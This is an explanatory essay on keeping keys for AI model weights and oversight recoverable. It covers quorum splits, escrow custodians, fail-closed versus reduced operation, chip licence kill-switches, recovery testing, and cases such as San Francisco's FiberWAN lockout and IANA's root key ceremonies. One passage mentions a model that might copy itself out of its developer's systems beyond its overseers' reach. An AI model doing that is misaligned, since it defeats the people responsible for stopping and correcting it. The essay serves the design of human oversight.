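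The bill is now close to becoming law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on Senator Banks's website, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders could release the text within days. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither location checks nor a sales ban would give the government a key to anyone's weights.

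### How far the objections reach stored weights

Much of the case against government access does not apply to a developer that wants to recover its own weights. Abelson and colleagues were worried about hundreds of billions of session keys, while the developer may have a few dozen keys worth escrowing. The developer can wait several days for a key, so a custodian can keep the keys offline and check each request in person. Deleting keys after use protects conversations, but a developer must keep the keys to its archived weights to be able to decrypt them later.

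However, a custodian with the key to a frontier model would attract the same state-backed attackers as the developer, and would probably have weaker defences. Suppose the developer's 3-of-5 quorum has a 0.001% chance of theft, as in the earlier example, and the developer then deposits a whole copy of the key with a firm that has a 2% chance of leaking it. The total chance of theft rises to about 2%, and the quorum does little to reduce it.

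The extra copy barely reduces the risk from ordinary accidents, because the quorum already has only a 0.001% chance of losing the key. It is worth having only for events that disable the whole company. If there is a 3% chance of such an event, and the escrow firm has a 5% chance of failing to produce its copy when asked, escrow cuts that risk of lockout from 3% to 0.15%. That reduction might justify a 2% chance of theft for an old model that rivals have long since overtaken, but almost certainly not for the developer's most capable one.

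Leaving the encrypted weights with a different custodian would reduce the danger, just as keeping them in a separate building does.

Abelson and colleagues warned that over the years a custodian might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor, and would still be able to decrypt. A contract can require the custodian to return the key in these cases, but the developer can't be sure that no copy of the key remains. It is safer to re-encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy every copy encrypted under the old one, if the developer can still find them all.

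An outside custodian also does not know the developer's staff. Abelson and colleagues observed that a supervisor inside a business can judge a request partly by recognising the person who makes it. A custodian who meets the developer's officers once every few years cannot do this, and a confirming telephone call is much less reassuring now that imitations of voices are convincing.

### Four possible arrangements

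There doesn't seem to be an established scheme for escrowing model weights, and the debates above were about telephone calls, laptops and chips. The blogger thezvi has suggested that others should take over Anthropic's weights if the company closes, which is a starting point, but a working scheme would also need named custodians and release terms. The closest ordinary practice is software escrow, in which a supplier leaves its source code with an agent, who gives it to a customer if the supplier fails or stops supporting the product.

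A developer has four broad choices, which it can combine.

| Arrangement | Normal release | Developer insolvent | Court order | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal recovery only | A quorum of staff agrees | An administrator takes over, but key holders may have left | The developer receives the order and can contest it | Executives with power over enough holders |
| Commercial escrow | Named officers ask, and the agent confirms in person | The agent releases to a named successor, unless creditors object | The agent may have to comply, perhaps in secret | The agent's staff or new owners, or an impostor |
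| Shares across institutions | Several institutions each check the request | A quorum releases to a named successor | One country's courts reach only the shares held there | A quorum that colludes |
| Government custody | A law or agreement sets the terms | The state keeps the key or passes it on | The state's own courts decide | The state itself, a later government or foreign spies |

Internal recovery is enough for failed devices, forgotten PINs and absent colleagues, and every developer needs it whatever else it chooses. It is less reliable if the developer becomes insolvent, because an administrator's main duty is usually to the creditors, who may want to sell the weights or stop paying to store them. Key holders who have lost their jobs also have little reason to help, so a developer could set aside money to pay them to stay until someone has moved the keys.

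The release terms need the most care in a commercial escrow contract. They should require the agent to tell several people at the developer about every request, wait a fixed time before releasing anything, and report any court order unless the law forbids it. A clause releasing the key on insolvency may not work as written. In the United States, bankruptcy law limits terms that take property from a company because it has become insolvent, and an agent facing rival claims will probably keep the key until a judge decides. The developer should expect an outage of months and make sure somebody pays for storage during it.

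Spreading shares over several institutions avoids having to trust any one of them. Suppose a university, a bank, a law firm and two research institutes hold a 3-of-5 split, each with the same 5% chance of failing to produce its share and 2% chance of leaking it. If these faults are independent, the chance that the group can't rebuild the key is about 0.12%, and the chance that a thief can rebuild it from leaked shares is about 0.008%. Both are far lower than with a single agent.

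The institutions' locations matter as much as their number. If three of the five are in one country, its courts could order the key rebuilt, or its government could block recovery by seizing three shares. No single government can do either if each country has at most two shares, which requires at least three countries. This arrangement may also require export licences if any of those countries restricts sending model weights abroad, so the lawyers should settle the successor's right to receive the weights before the developer splits the key.

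For a developer that has promised to keep weights indefinitely, the most attractive option is internal recovery backed by shares of this kind. The institutions holding the shares would have to confirm every year or so that they still had them, and somebody would have to pay the institutions after the developer was gone.

Government custody has advantages, since states usually outlive companies and already guard secrets of comparable value. But a government may want the model for its own purposes, and a developer would find it hard to detect or challenge misuse. Clipper's two agencies were a weak safeguard against this because both answered to the same president. A government might reasonably want to stop a bankrupt developer's weights from going to the highest bidder, but it could do that without holding the key if it had the power to block the sale.

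Log keys need different treatment from weight keys. After an accident, a developer's managers may prefer that nobody can read the logs, so a recovery key that only they control gives little assurance to anyone else. An outside auditor could hold a copy under terms that require it to notify the developer before each use but not to get the developer's consent. This third-party access would be open rather than secret, which removes one of the main objections from 1997. The developer could also create a new log key each month and wrap each one separately for the auditor, who would release only the keys for the months an investigator needed.

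## What should happen when overseers cannot produce their key

A 3-of-5 quorum can fail even when all five key shares are intact in their safes, because the holders may be on holiday, ill, dead, working for a competitor, unwilling to help or legally forbidden to help.

Absence is the most common of these problems. Suppose each holder is out of reach 10% of the time, independently of the others. A 3-of-5 quorum is then unavailable about 0.9% of the time, or about three days a year, and a 2-of-3 quorum is unavailable about ten days a year. A 4-of-5 quorum, which did well when the only dangers were lost and stolen shares, is unavailable about 30 days a year. Holidays make these figures worse because people tend to take them at the same time.

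Unlike most absences, a key holder's death or resignation doesn't resolve itself. If two of five holders leave and nobody replaces them, a 3-of-5 quorum effectively becomes 3-of-3, and each remaining holder has a veto. A developer should therefore replace the first holder who leaves without waiting for a second.

Refusal and legal prohibition are harder to plan for because they can start without warning, and a legal order can bar several key holders at once.

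### The San Francisco network in 2008

In July 2008 San Francisco lost administrative control of its computer network for 12 days because one employee would not give up the passwords. Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, had built the network, FiberWAN, which served more than 65 city departments. *People v. Childs*, the appeal court's judgment (published on FindLaw), describes how he became the only person who could manage it.

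At first, other engineers had access too. In spring 2007 Childs's assistant returned from another assignment and found the administrative passwords had changed. Childs refused to share the new ones. His manager knew this made Childs a single point of failure, but put off a confrontation because the project was nearly finished and he feared Childs would work less. The manager also expected he could reset the passwords with the equipment's built-in recovery feature.

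Childs had disabled that feature on some devices. On the core ones, he kept the configurations, the settings the network needed to run, only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Resetting a password required a restart, which would have erased them.

On July 9, officials told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, and later gave them wrong passwords. A police inspector warned him that refusing could be a crime, but he still did not give them the correct ones. Police arrested him on July 12, and nine days later he gave the passwords to the mayor through his lawyer. The first login attempt still failed, apparently because he had set the core devices to accept administrator logins from only one computer.

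The network kept running throughout, but nobody could diagnose a fault, change a setting or connect a new department. The city had to postpone a power cut planned for July 19 because losing power might have wiped the configurations. It paid consultants $646,000 to evaluate the network and spent $220,000 in staff time regaining access. An expert testified that rebuilding the configurations would have cost $300,000. The response cost more partly because staff had found equipment that might have let Childs connect from outside without leaving a record.

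A jury convicted Childs in 2010. He was sentenced to four years in prison and ordered to pay $1,485,791. An appeal court upheld the conviction and the payment order in October 2013, after he had served his sentence, according to ABA Journal's *Password-hoarding computer engineer was properly convicted, appeals court says*. Childs said he was protecting the network from managers he considered careless about security. He may have believed it, but the city needed the passwords either way, and legal action was a slow way to get them. Managers had known about the problem for more than a year and could have dealt with it while Childs was still cooperating on other things.

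### Stopping, restarting, changing and inspecting

San Francisco could have switched its network off at any time, but it could not change the network, inspect its settings or be sure of starting it again. An AI developer should treat the powers to stop, change, inspect and restart a system as separate, because losing a key affects each one differently.

As long as people control the machines and their power supply, they can stop a model without a key by cutting the power. Losing an oversight key therefore mainly threatens their ability to correct and inspect the model. Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, for example, only tested and signed code may run beside protected weights, so a developer that lost its signing quorum could not load a corrected model or a new monitoring tool. A developer that can neither correct nor inspect its model may have to choose between stopping it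 and letting it run as it is.

Restarting a model usually requires a key, because the machines have to decrypt the weights again. If the only readable copy of the weights is in the memory of a running server, cutting the power destroys it, just as a power cut would have erased Childs's configurations. Unplugging the network cables is often a better first step, because it stops the model from affecting anyone outside but leaves the memory intact while engineers check that the decryption key works. If the model can still do harm inside the building, they should cut the power anyway.

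Controlling the power supply does not let overseers stop copies of the model held elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, or a thief or a customer has a readable copy, somebody else decides whether the model runs. Thiergart and colleagues also consider that a model might try to copy itself out of the developer's systems, in which case its original overseers might not know which machines to switch off.

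Hardware can also be out of reach. A developer renting chips abroad depends on the data centre's staff to disconnect them, and smugglers will not disconnect stolen chips. Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in an unknown place.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in 2026

Anthropic withdrew its two newest models on June 12, 2026 and restored them 19 days later. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A source familiar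 with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company could therefore still correct the system while users had no access to it. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic reopened that model to the public the next day.

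This was an easy case of a reversible stop. Anthropic controlled the service, and nothing suggests that it lost a key. It had to cut off users, which is much less demanding than shutting down every machine and restarting from encrypted files. Its other models stayed available, so customers could use those in the meantime.

Restarting took many more people than stopping. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, announced the order in a phone call to Anthropic's chief executive. Two government bodies then rejected the company's first fixes, and agency heads had to approve the later ones. Making a model easier to stop than to restart is sensible, but the people involved should know the restart terms beforehand. Anthropic complained that the order had not come from a transparent process set out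 in law.

The order could also have left too few key holders for a quorum. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. If three of the five people holding an oversight key for these models had been foreign nationals, the company might have lost the use of that key at 5:21 p.m. even though every share was intact. Lawyers would have to decide whether approving a change counts as "access" to a model, and few key holders would want to risk violating the order in an emergency.

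### Stopping, carrying on or doing less

If a system needs regular approval from its overseers, its designers have to decide what happens when the approval does not come. The system can stop (fail closed), carry on (fail open), or switch to reduced operation, keeping only its safer functions. In reduced operation, a model might still answer questions but lose its ability to run programs or spend money, or an older model might take its place. Anthropic does something similar for single requests. When Fable 5's classifier blocks one, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

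Whether to stop the model depends on the cost of a wrongful stop, the harm the model could do without supervision and the chance that something is wrong with it. Suppose a developer's overseers miss their weekly check-in and need ten days to assemble a quorum. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, or about $129 million a day. If one model earns roughly a fifth of that, $25 million a day, a ten-day stop costs $250 million.

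Suppose also that a serious fault that the overseers would have caught does $10 billion of damage if the model runs normally. Reduced operation gives up $100 million of revenue but prevents 90% of the damage. Let q be the chance of such a fault during the ten days. A stop is wrongful only if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × $250 million. Running unsupervised has an expected cost of q × $10 billion. Under reduced operation, the lost revenue counts only if there is no fault, because the overseers would have stopped a faulty model anyway. Its expected cost is therefore (1 − q) × $100 million plus q × $1 billion.

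| Chance of a serious fault | Carry on | Reduced operation | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $109 million | $248 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $145 million | $238 million |
| 20% | $2 billion | $280 million | $200 million |

Stopping costs less than carrying on once the chance of a fault exceeds about 2.4%, but reduced operation costs less than either when that chance is between roughly 1.1% and 13%. If the possible damage were $1 trillion, a full stop would cost the least once the chance exceeded about 0.15%. A developer that thinks its model could cause a catastrophe should therefore make it fail closed in nearly all circumstances.

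These inputs are guesses, and revenue is a poor measure of the harm if hospitals or emergency services rely on the model. Stopping does less damage when there is a good fallback. FutureSearch forecast that the Fable suspension would do limited financial damage because Anthropic's fastest-growing product ran on models the order did not cover.

The chance of a fault also depends on why the overseers are missing. If all five are on holiday, their absence is little evidence of a fault, but it is much more worrying if they stopped answering just after a security alert. A longer absence does not by itself favour a stop, because each day adds to the revenue lost by stopping as well as to the risk of running. But the longer the absence goes unexplained, the less likely it is to have a harmless cause. A reasonable default is to reduce operation at once, and to stop after a few days unless somebody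 has established what happened to the overseers.

### Weapons that must always work and never misfire

Nuclear planners have had to weigh a similar pair of errors since the 1950s. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available when they order their use, and never to go off otherwise. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* calls this the "always-never dilemma", because measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. War on the Rocks observes that states that put "always" first may accept a greater risk of unauthorised use, and in extreme cases might build a "dead hand" system that would launch missiles even if their leaders were dead.

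A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a weapon. Soldiers can keep and move the weapon, but they cannot arm it until someone higher up sends the code. Modern PALs allow only a limited number of tries, according to Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*. On some types, too many wrong codes disable the weapon until a factory reassembles it, so the designers accepted the risk of a lockout in order to stop thieves.

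Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that the United States first ordered PALs because it worried that a host country or an invading army might seize weapons stationed abroad. Many senior officers resisted, partly because they distrusted President Kennedy and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. For years the code for missiles in the United States was reportedly eight zeros. An older safeguard on those missiles required two officers to turn keys several metres apart at almost the same moment. Bellovin repeats a second-hand story that launch officers independently worked out how one person could turn both keys, using a string tied to a spoon fastened to the other key. People who fear that a control will stop them doing their job often find a way round it, and an AI developer's key holders might do so by writing down each other's PINs.

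The US Navy left PALs off its weapons at sea, largely because messages do not reliably reach submarines. Instead, a launch required several keys and most of the crew to take part. A developer with a remote data centre could similarly keep enough key holders on site to form a quorum when communications fail.

The other way to cope with an unreachable leader is to delegate authority. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised advance instructions letting a few top commanders use nuclear weapons if a major attack had begun and they could not reach him. He kept tightening the wording so that nobody would assume this authority "through accident or misinformation" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The instructions described the kinds of attack that qualified, and the authority lasted only until a commander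 could reach the president or a lawful substitute.

Delegation is still dangerous. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely. Time pressure adds to the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that a president who believes the only choices are to launch immediately or do nothing may launch on a false alarm or fail to respond to a real attack. It proposes a third option, which is to decide while under attack. Reduced operation gives an AI developer a similar middle option.

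The order to launch a nuclear weapon needs the strongest lock because nobody can reverse a launch. Stopping a model is different because a developer can usually restart it, so the developer can let many people stop the model and require a strict quorum only to restart or change it. Eisenhower's conditions suit those restricted decisions well. The developer can name the deputies, list the circumstances in which they may act, and end their authority when the usual overseers return.

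### Chip licences that expire

Some researchers want AI chips to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. A licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles. The chip checks the regulator's signature, records the licence as used and counts down the remaining cycles as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

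*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such licences as a "pause button" that works even on chips already in use, since the regulator only has to stop renewing them. Offline chips can receive licences on physical media. When a licence runs out, the chip could shut down or run at reduced capacity, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

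Petrie's 2025 design is harder to bypass. It puts thousands of small security circuits in each chip, and each one controls something the chip needs, such as part of its arithmetic. Each circuit generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

If the regulator lost every copy of its issuing key, it could not sign any more licences, and working chips would halt one after another. Petrie lists this among the possible attacks and concludes that it would disable the chips permanently. The proposed defences are encrypted backups in different places, hardware security modules and strong physical security. If there were a million chips worth $30,000 each, losing the key without those backups could disable $30 billion of hardware in about a week.

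Recovery would be easier in the firmware version, where the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. The manufacturer could sign an update containing a new one, as long as it still had its own signing key. In the later design, the manufacturer builds the public key permanently into the circuits, which prevents attackers from replacing it but also prevents anyone else from doing so.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days to allow time to restore a broken connection, which would also give a regulator time to find a backup key. But in the 2025 design, any chip that lost power during the search would immediately need a new licence. Owners of chips with the firmware version could store unused licences. Petrie treats this as a way to evade a halt and suggests that regulators demand proof of use before issuing more, but stored licences would also let honest owners keep running their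 chips after a key loss.

Petrie recommends using separate issuing keys for different batches of chips to limit theft. This also limits the damage from losing a key. With ten batches of 100,000 chips, the expected number of disabled chips is the same as with a single key, but one accident is much less likely to disable them all. Combining several kinds of security circuit increases the risk of lockout if each kind needs its own key and the chip needs every kind, because losing any one key then halts the chip. The manufacturer could reduce that risk by building in a spare public key for each kind, as with code signing.

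### Deputies, successors and emergency accounts

The simplest remedy for absence is to give each key holder a deputy with a copy of the same share. If every holder and deputy is out of reach 10% of the time, independently, a 3-of-5 quorum is unavailable for about five minutes a year, compared with three days without deputies. But deputies also increase the number of copies that could be stolen from five to ten. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief can assemble three different shares rises from 0.001% to 0.008%.

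An approval workflow can keep a deputy's authority inactive until the holder has missed several calls, and end it when the holder returns. A thief might try to make the holder seem absent, for instance by taking over the holder's phone number. The system should therefore notify everyone when a deputy takes over, and never let a deputy appoint another deputy.

Succession rules should specify who replaces a key holder who will not return, who confirms the death or resignation, and how many remaining holders must approve the change. If personnel records alone can trigger a replacement, anyone who can edit those records can install an accomplice. Requiring the usual quorum to approve a successor prevents this, but it fails once too few holders are left, so the developer also needs a separate, slower procedure, such as a board decision with several weeks' notice. A holder who refuses to cooperate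 should also lose their role quickly. San Francisco's managers let Childs keep sole access long after he had refused to share it.

Developers should also check that no single legal order could disqualify so many holders that a quorum is impossible. With a 3-of-5 quorum, at least three holders must be US nationals or at least three must be foreign nationals, so an order against the larger group would leave too few holders for a quorum. A 3-of-6 quorum with three of each would survive an order against either group. However, on the earlier assumptions, the extra share doubles the chance of theft to about 0.002%, and either group could act without the other. A US developer might reasonably decide that its own government is far more likely to bar foreigners than Americans, and so keep five holders and make sure at least three are US nationals.

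An emergency account, often called "break-glass", lets someone bypass the normal approvals when nothing else works. Developers typically keep its password in a sealed envelope or a safe. Before taking time off, Childs once gave his manager a sealed envelope that he said contained the FiberWAN passwords. The manager returned it unopened, so he never learned whether it did. Childs also installed modems that let him reach the network in an emergency, but they did not log who used them.

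A useful emergency account needs a password that someone other than its author has checked, and an alarm that goes off whenever anyone logs in. The account is also a target for thieves. If there is a 0.5% chance that someone copies the password and a 0.001% chance that someone steals a 3-of-5 key, the account is 500 times as likely to be compromised as the key. The developer can limit the damage by letting the account stop the model and read recent logs, but not change the model, restart it or export its weights. A thief could then still interrupt the service and read private records, which is serious but much less so than stealing the model.

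## Testing that recovery works

People who have never opened their backup may have good reasons to believe it works, but they don't know that it does. For example, Terry Childs's manager once held a sealed envelope that supposedly contained San Francisco's network passwords, and gave it back unopened. Some tests also prove less than they seem to. Basel-Stadt's procedure included a trial decryption, but that needed only one readable stick per password, so it didn't show that the spares worked.

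### What each test shows

The smallest test is for one holder to open one share. The holder takes it out of the safe, enters the PIN and compares the share's check value with the one on record. A match shows that the device can still read the share and that the holder knows the PIN. It doesn't show that the developer still has software to combine the shares, or that the key still opens anything important.

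Rebuilding the key tests several shares at once. With a 3-of-5 split, two sessions cover all five shares. Holders 1, 2 and 3 rebuild the key first, then holders 3, 4 and 5. If both groups get the right key, every share is good. Some secrets can be tested only by using them. Thales' *Best Practices* warns that owners can check the secret shared by cloned HSMs only by trying a cloning or a backup.

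A correctly rebuilt key may still fail to decrypt the files, because backup software can go on encrypting to another key that nobody holds any more. The next test is therefore to decrypt real data. Distrust's *Disaster Recovery* describes a design with a small version of this test at setup. The participants create a key pair, split the private half and encrypt a random string with the public half. They then restart the computer, rebuild the key from the shares and decrypt the string. They seal the shares in bags and hand them out only after this test.

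Decrypting a random string on the day the key is split catches a bad split before it can cause any loss. But this test doesn't show that the devices will still work five years later, or that the developer will be able to recover a real backup then. The developer should later decrypt one chunk from its newest backup and one from its oldest.

The most complete test is to restore a model on clean hardware without help from the people who normally run it. Someone from another team follows the written instructions, obtains the key through the quorum, decrypts the weights and starts the model. Checksums can confirm that the weights match the originals. To check that the model runs properly, the tester can ask it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with the original ones, although differences in rounding may change a few.

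A full restore can reveal missing software, an expired login or a step that only one engineer knows. It is also expensive, because holding two terabytes of weights in memory takes at least eleven accelerators with 192 gigabytes each. A developer working to the SL5 standard would need them inside a weight enclave.

### How quickly unchecked shares decay

Suppose a developer splits a key 3-of-5, and each share has a 2% chance of being lost each year, independently of the others. If nobody checks for ten years, each share survives with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so it is missing with probability 18.3%. Recovery fails if at least three shares are missing, and the chance of that is

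10 × 0.183³ × 0.817² + 5 × 0.183⁴ × 0.817 + 0.183⁵ ≈ 4.6%.

If staff check every share once a year and replace any that are missing, recovery fails only when at least three shares disappear within the same year. The probability of this is about 0.0078% a year, or 0.08% over the decade.

| Years | Chance that recovery fails, no checks | Chance that recovery fails, yearly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76% | 0.04% |
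| 10 | 4.6% | 0.08% |
| 20 | 21% | 0.16% |
| 30 | 42% | 0.23% |

The bottom rows matter most to a developer that has promised to keep its weights for as long as it exists.

These figures assume that checks catch every kind of loss. Staff who only confirm that an envelope is still in the safe will miss a memory stick whose data can no longer be read. If half of all losses were like this, they alone would make recovery fail about 0.75% of the time after ten years, roughly ten times the rate when checks catch every loss.

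If each of five shares has a 2% chance of being lost in a given year, the developer should expect to lose about one share per decade. A missing share may have been stolen, so if nobody can explain the loss, the holders should split the key again, as they would after a holder leaves.

The five shares can be checked one at a time, about ten weeks apart, so that all are covered within a year. If every holder uses the same model of stick and that model is starting to fail, staff may then find out after ten weeks instead of twelve months.

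### What a check exposes to theft

Opening a share exposes it to anyone in the room, and to any camera or malicious software there. One share is useless alone, but a thief could collect several over repeated checks. Suppose each opening has a 0.1% chance of giving a thief a copy. After ten yearly checks of all five shares, the chance that a thief has three of them is about 0.001%. Quarterly checks would cut the ten-year chance of lockout from 0.08% to 0.005%, but raise the chance of theft to about 0.06%. A developer that fears theft more than loss should probably stay with yearly checks.

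Rebuilding the key is far more dangerous than checking the shares one at a time, because the whole key is briefly in one machine. If each session also had a 0.1% chance of leaking the key, ten yearly sessions would give a 1% chance of theft, about a thousand times the risk from the separate checks. It makes sense to rebuild the key only at setup and after each new split, and to do it inside an HSM or on an offline computer that staff destroy afterwards.

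A decryption test exposes whatever it decrypts, so staff can limit the exposure by decrypting a single one-gigabyte chunk of a two-terabyte model. A full restore exposes the entire model to people outside the usual team. Staff can reduce the possible damage by practising on a retired model that rivals have overtaken, but this is a valid test only if restoring that model follows the same steps and depends on the same higher-level keys as restoring the current one.

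Tests can also cause the loss they are meant to prevent. A Thales Luna HSM erases everything on it after three consecutive failed logins by its security officer, and the owner cannot change that limit. A successful login resets the count. A tester who gets the password wrong once should stop and find out why.

### Key ceremonies for the internet's root

The Domain Name System uses digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. One root key, the key signing key (KSK), signs the working keys, which sign the root zone, the list at the top of the system. Servers worldwide check signatures starting from the KSK, so changing it means updating all of them. IANA, the part of the non-profit ICANN that looks after the root, keeps the private key in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

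About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites to sign the working keys for a coming quarter. Davies (2020), IANA's head, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design aims mainly to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace the key if it knows someone has accessed it.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven "crypto officers" to activate a hardware security module. Each site has a separate group of seven, and none of the officers may be connected with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that holds the working keys. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), participants pass fingerprint and retinal scanners to enter, and the officers use metal keys to open safe deposit boxes containing their smart cards. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344,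 which IANA prints in its public policy, so nobody can be locked out by forgetting it. Security depends on the boxes, the safes and the people watching.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists the other roles, which include a ceremony administrator, controllers for the safes, and internal and external witnesses. The participants follow a script that covers every step, and may depart from it only if witnesses see the change and somebody records it as an exception. Participants can interrupt if something worries them. IANA streams the ceremony and publishes the scripts, software and recordings.

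Regular ceremonies show that the HSMs, cards and officers work. They are weaker evidence that recovery works, because recovery uses different people. IANA encrypts its backups of the KSK under another key and splits that key among seven other people, any five of whom can rebuild it. Each of them must prove every year that they still have their share. If each share had a 2% chance of being lost each year, a split like this left unchecked for ten years would have about a 12% chance of becoming unrecoverable. Checking the shares yearly and replacing lost ones would cut that to 0.26%.

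The policy also requires written procedures for the loss of two to four recovery shares, the loss of more than four, and the loss of every copy of the KSK.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff could not open one of the safes to fit a new lock. The existing lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. At first they were unsure whether the lock had failed or the controller had made a mistake. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the drilling triggered the lock's anti-burglary defences. The ceremony took place four days late, the first delay in ten years.

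Internet users didn't notice the failed safe, because the ceremony was for signatures covering April to June and IANA had almost seven weeks before it needed them. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) also mentioned that the ceremony could move to the complete replica site in Virginia.

The next ceremony, due on April 23, was harder to hold because the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. IANA had spread them around the world to make collusion difficult, and Davies called that dispersal "your worst enemy" when recovering from this kind of threat. Domain Incite (2020) reported that without a ceremony, checks on the root's signatures would start to fail in July unless ICANN removed the signatures altogether as a last resort.

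IANA considered drilling the deposit boxes or having officers send in their keys. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the officers' credentials without them present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. IANA compromised by having four officers wrap their box keys in opaque material and send them in tamper-evident bags to four different staff members, who opened the bags only during the ceremony while the officers watched by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) reports that seven people were in the room, all of them staff.

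The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that IANA would not need another ceremony until February 2021. Pavez (2020) announced the same plan for the February ceremony. Signatures made in advance could be stolen, so IANA held back the later ones and released them three months at a time. It had changed its policy to allow the extra signatures on April 7, just over two weeks before the ceremony. Davies acknowledged that the facilities could operate with fewer officers than normally required in an emergency, but said nobody had clearly defined when this was allowed.

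An AI developer could prepare in the same way for the loss of a signing quorum. For example, it could sign an approval to return to an older version of its software and lock that approval away until it is needed. This works only for decisions the signers can foresee, so they couldn't approve a fix for a fault nobody has found yet. They also couldn't sign chip licences in advance under Petrie's later design, because each licence has to match a random number the chip has just generated.

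### Replacing the root key in October 2026

In October 2026 ICANN changed the KSK for the second time. It had planned to do so in 2021, according to a timeline on the site of NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group, but the pandemic delayed the change. IANA generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSM model. It generated the replacement in April 2024.

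ICANN published the new key on January 11, 2025, 21 months before using it. Servers that update their trusted keys automatically accept a new key only after detecting it for 30 days, and an administrator has to add it to the others. ICANN announced that more than 95% of the servers that report their status had accepted the key by July 2026.

ICANN switched to the new key on October 11. Four days later it reported that the switch had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. It plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the deletion of the old key and the creation of the next key for April.

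The change went well, but it was planned and the old key still worked. Replacing a key that has disappeared is much harder. In 2020 Davies raised the possibility of a standby key that servers would already trust, kept in a different place from the working key. An AI developer that has given its machines a spare public key should practise switching to it, because some forgotten machine may still trust only the old key.

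### Google's password manager

The IANA staff knew which safe they had to open, but *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure at Google in which engineers had to discover what they needed as they went along.

On September 27, 2012, Google's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the Wi-Fi password on the company's buses had changed. So many people looked it up in an internal password manager that they overloaded the system, which Google had built years earlier for a small group of administrators. The main copy stopped responding, the traffic was sent to the second copy, and the second copy failed too.

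The service had not failed in five years, so the engineer on call had never dealt with an outage. Restarting it required a smart card for an HSM, and the cards were in safes at several offices. Staff at one office could not open their safe because its combination was stored in the password manager, the service that was down. A colleague elsewhere remembered the combination to another safe, but the card inside appeared not to work. The first group drilled their safe open, and their cards appeared not to work either. Eventually somebody realised that they had been inserting the cards the wrong way round.

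Google had spare copies of both the service and the card, and nothing was permanently lost. A drill in which someone restarted the service from cold, without using the password manager, would probably have revealed that the combination was missing and shown which way the card went in. Nobody had seen a reason to run one, because the service had gone five years without a failure.

### What an auditor should ask for

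An auditor can judge a recovery scheme without seeing any keys. No AI developer appears to publish evidence that it can recover its weight or oversight keys, and no current rule written for AI appears to require it. The SL5 draft still omits contingency planning. FedRAMP asks its most demanding class to do a sample restore, which shows that some files are readable but not that five people still have their key shares. Outside AI, the PKI Consortium grades key management on a five-level scale, and the top level requires a complete key inventory that the organisation frequently validates.

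The auditor should first ask for dated proof that every share is readable, including the spares. Each record should include the result of the check and the name of a witness, since a holder who has lost a share may be tempted to report it as readable. A developer could publish the dates of these checks without helping a thief much. If a company has promised to preserve old models, the date it last decrypted each one would be better evidence that they can still be recovered than the promise itself.

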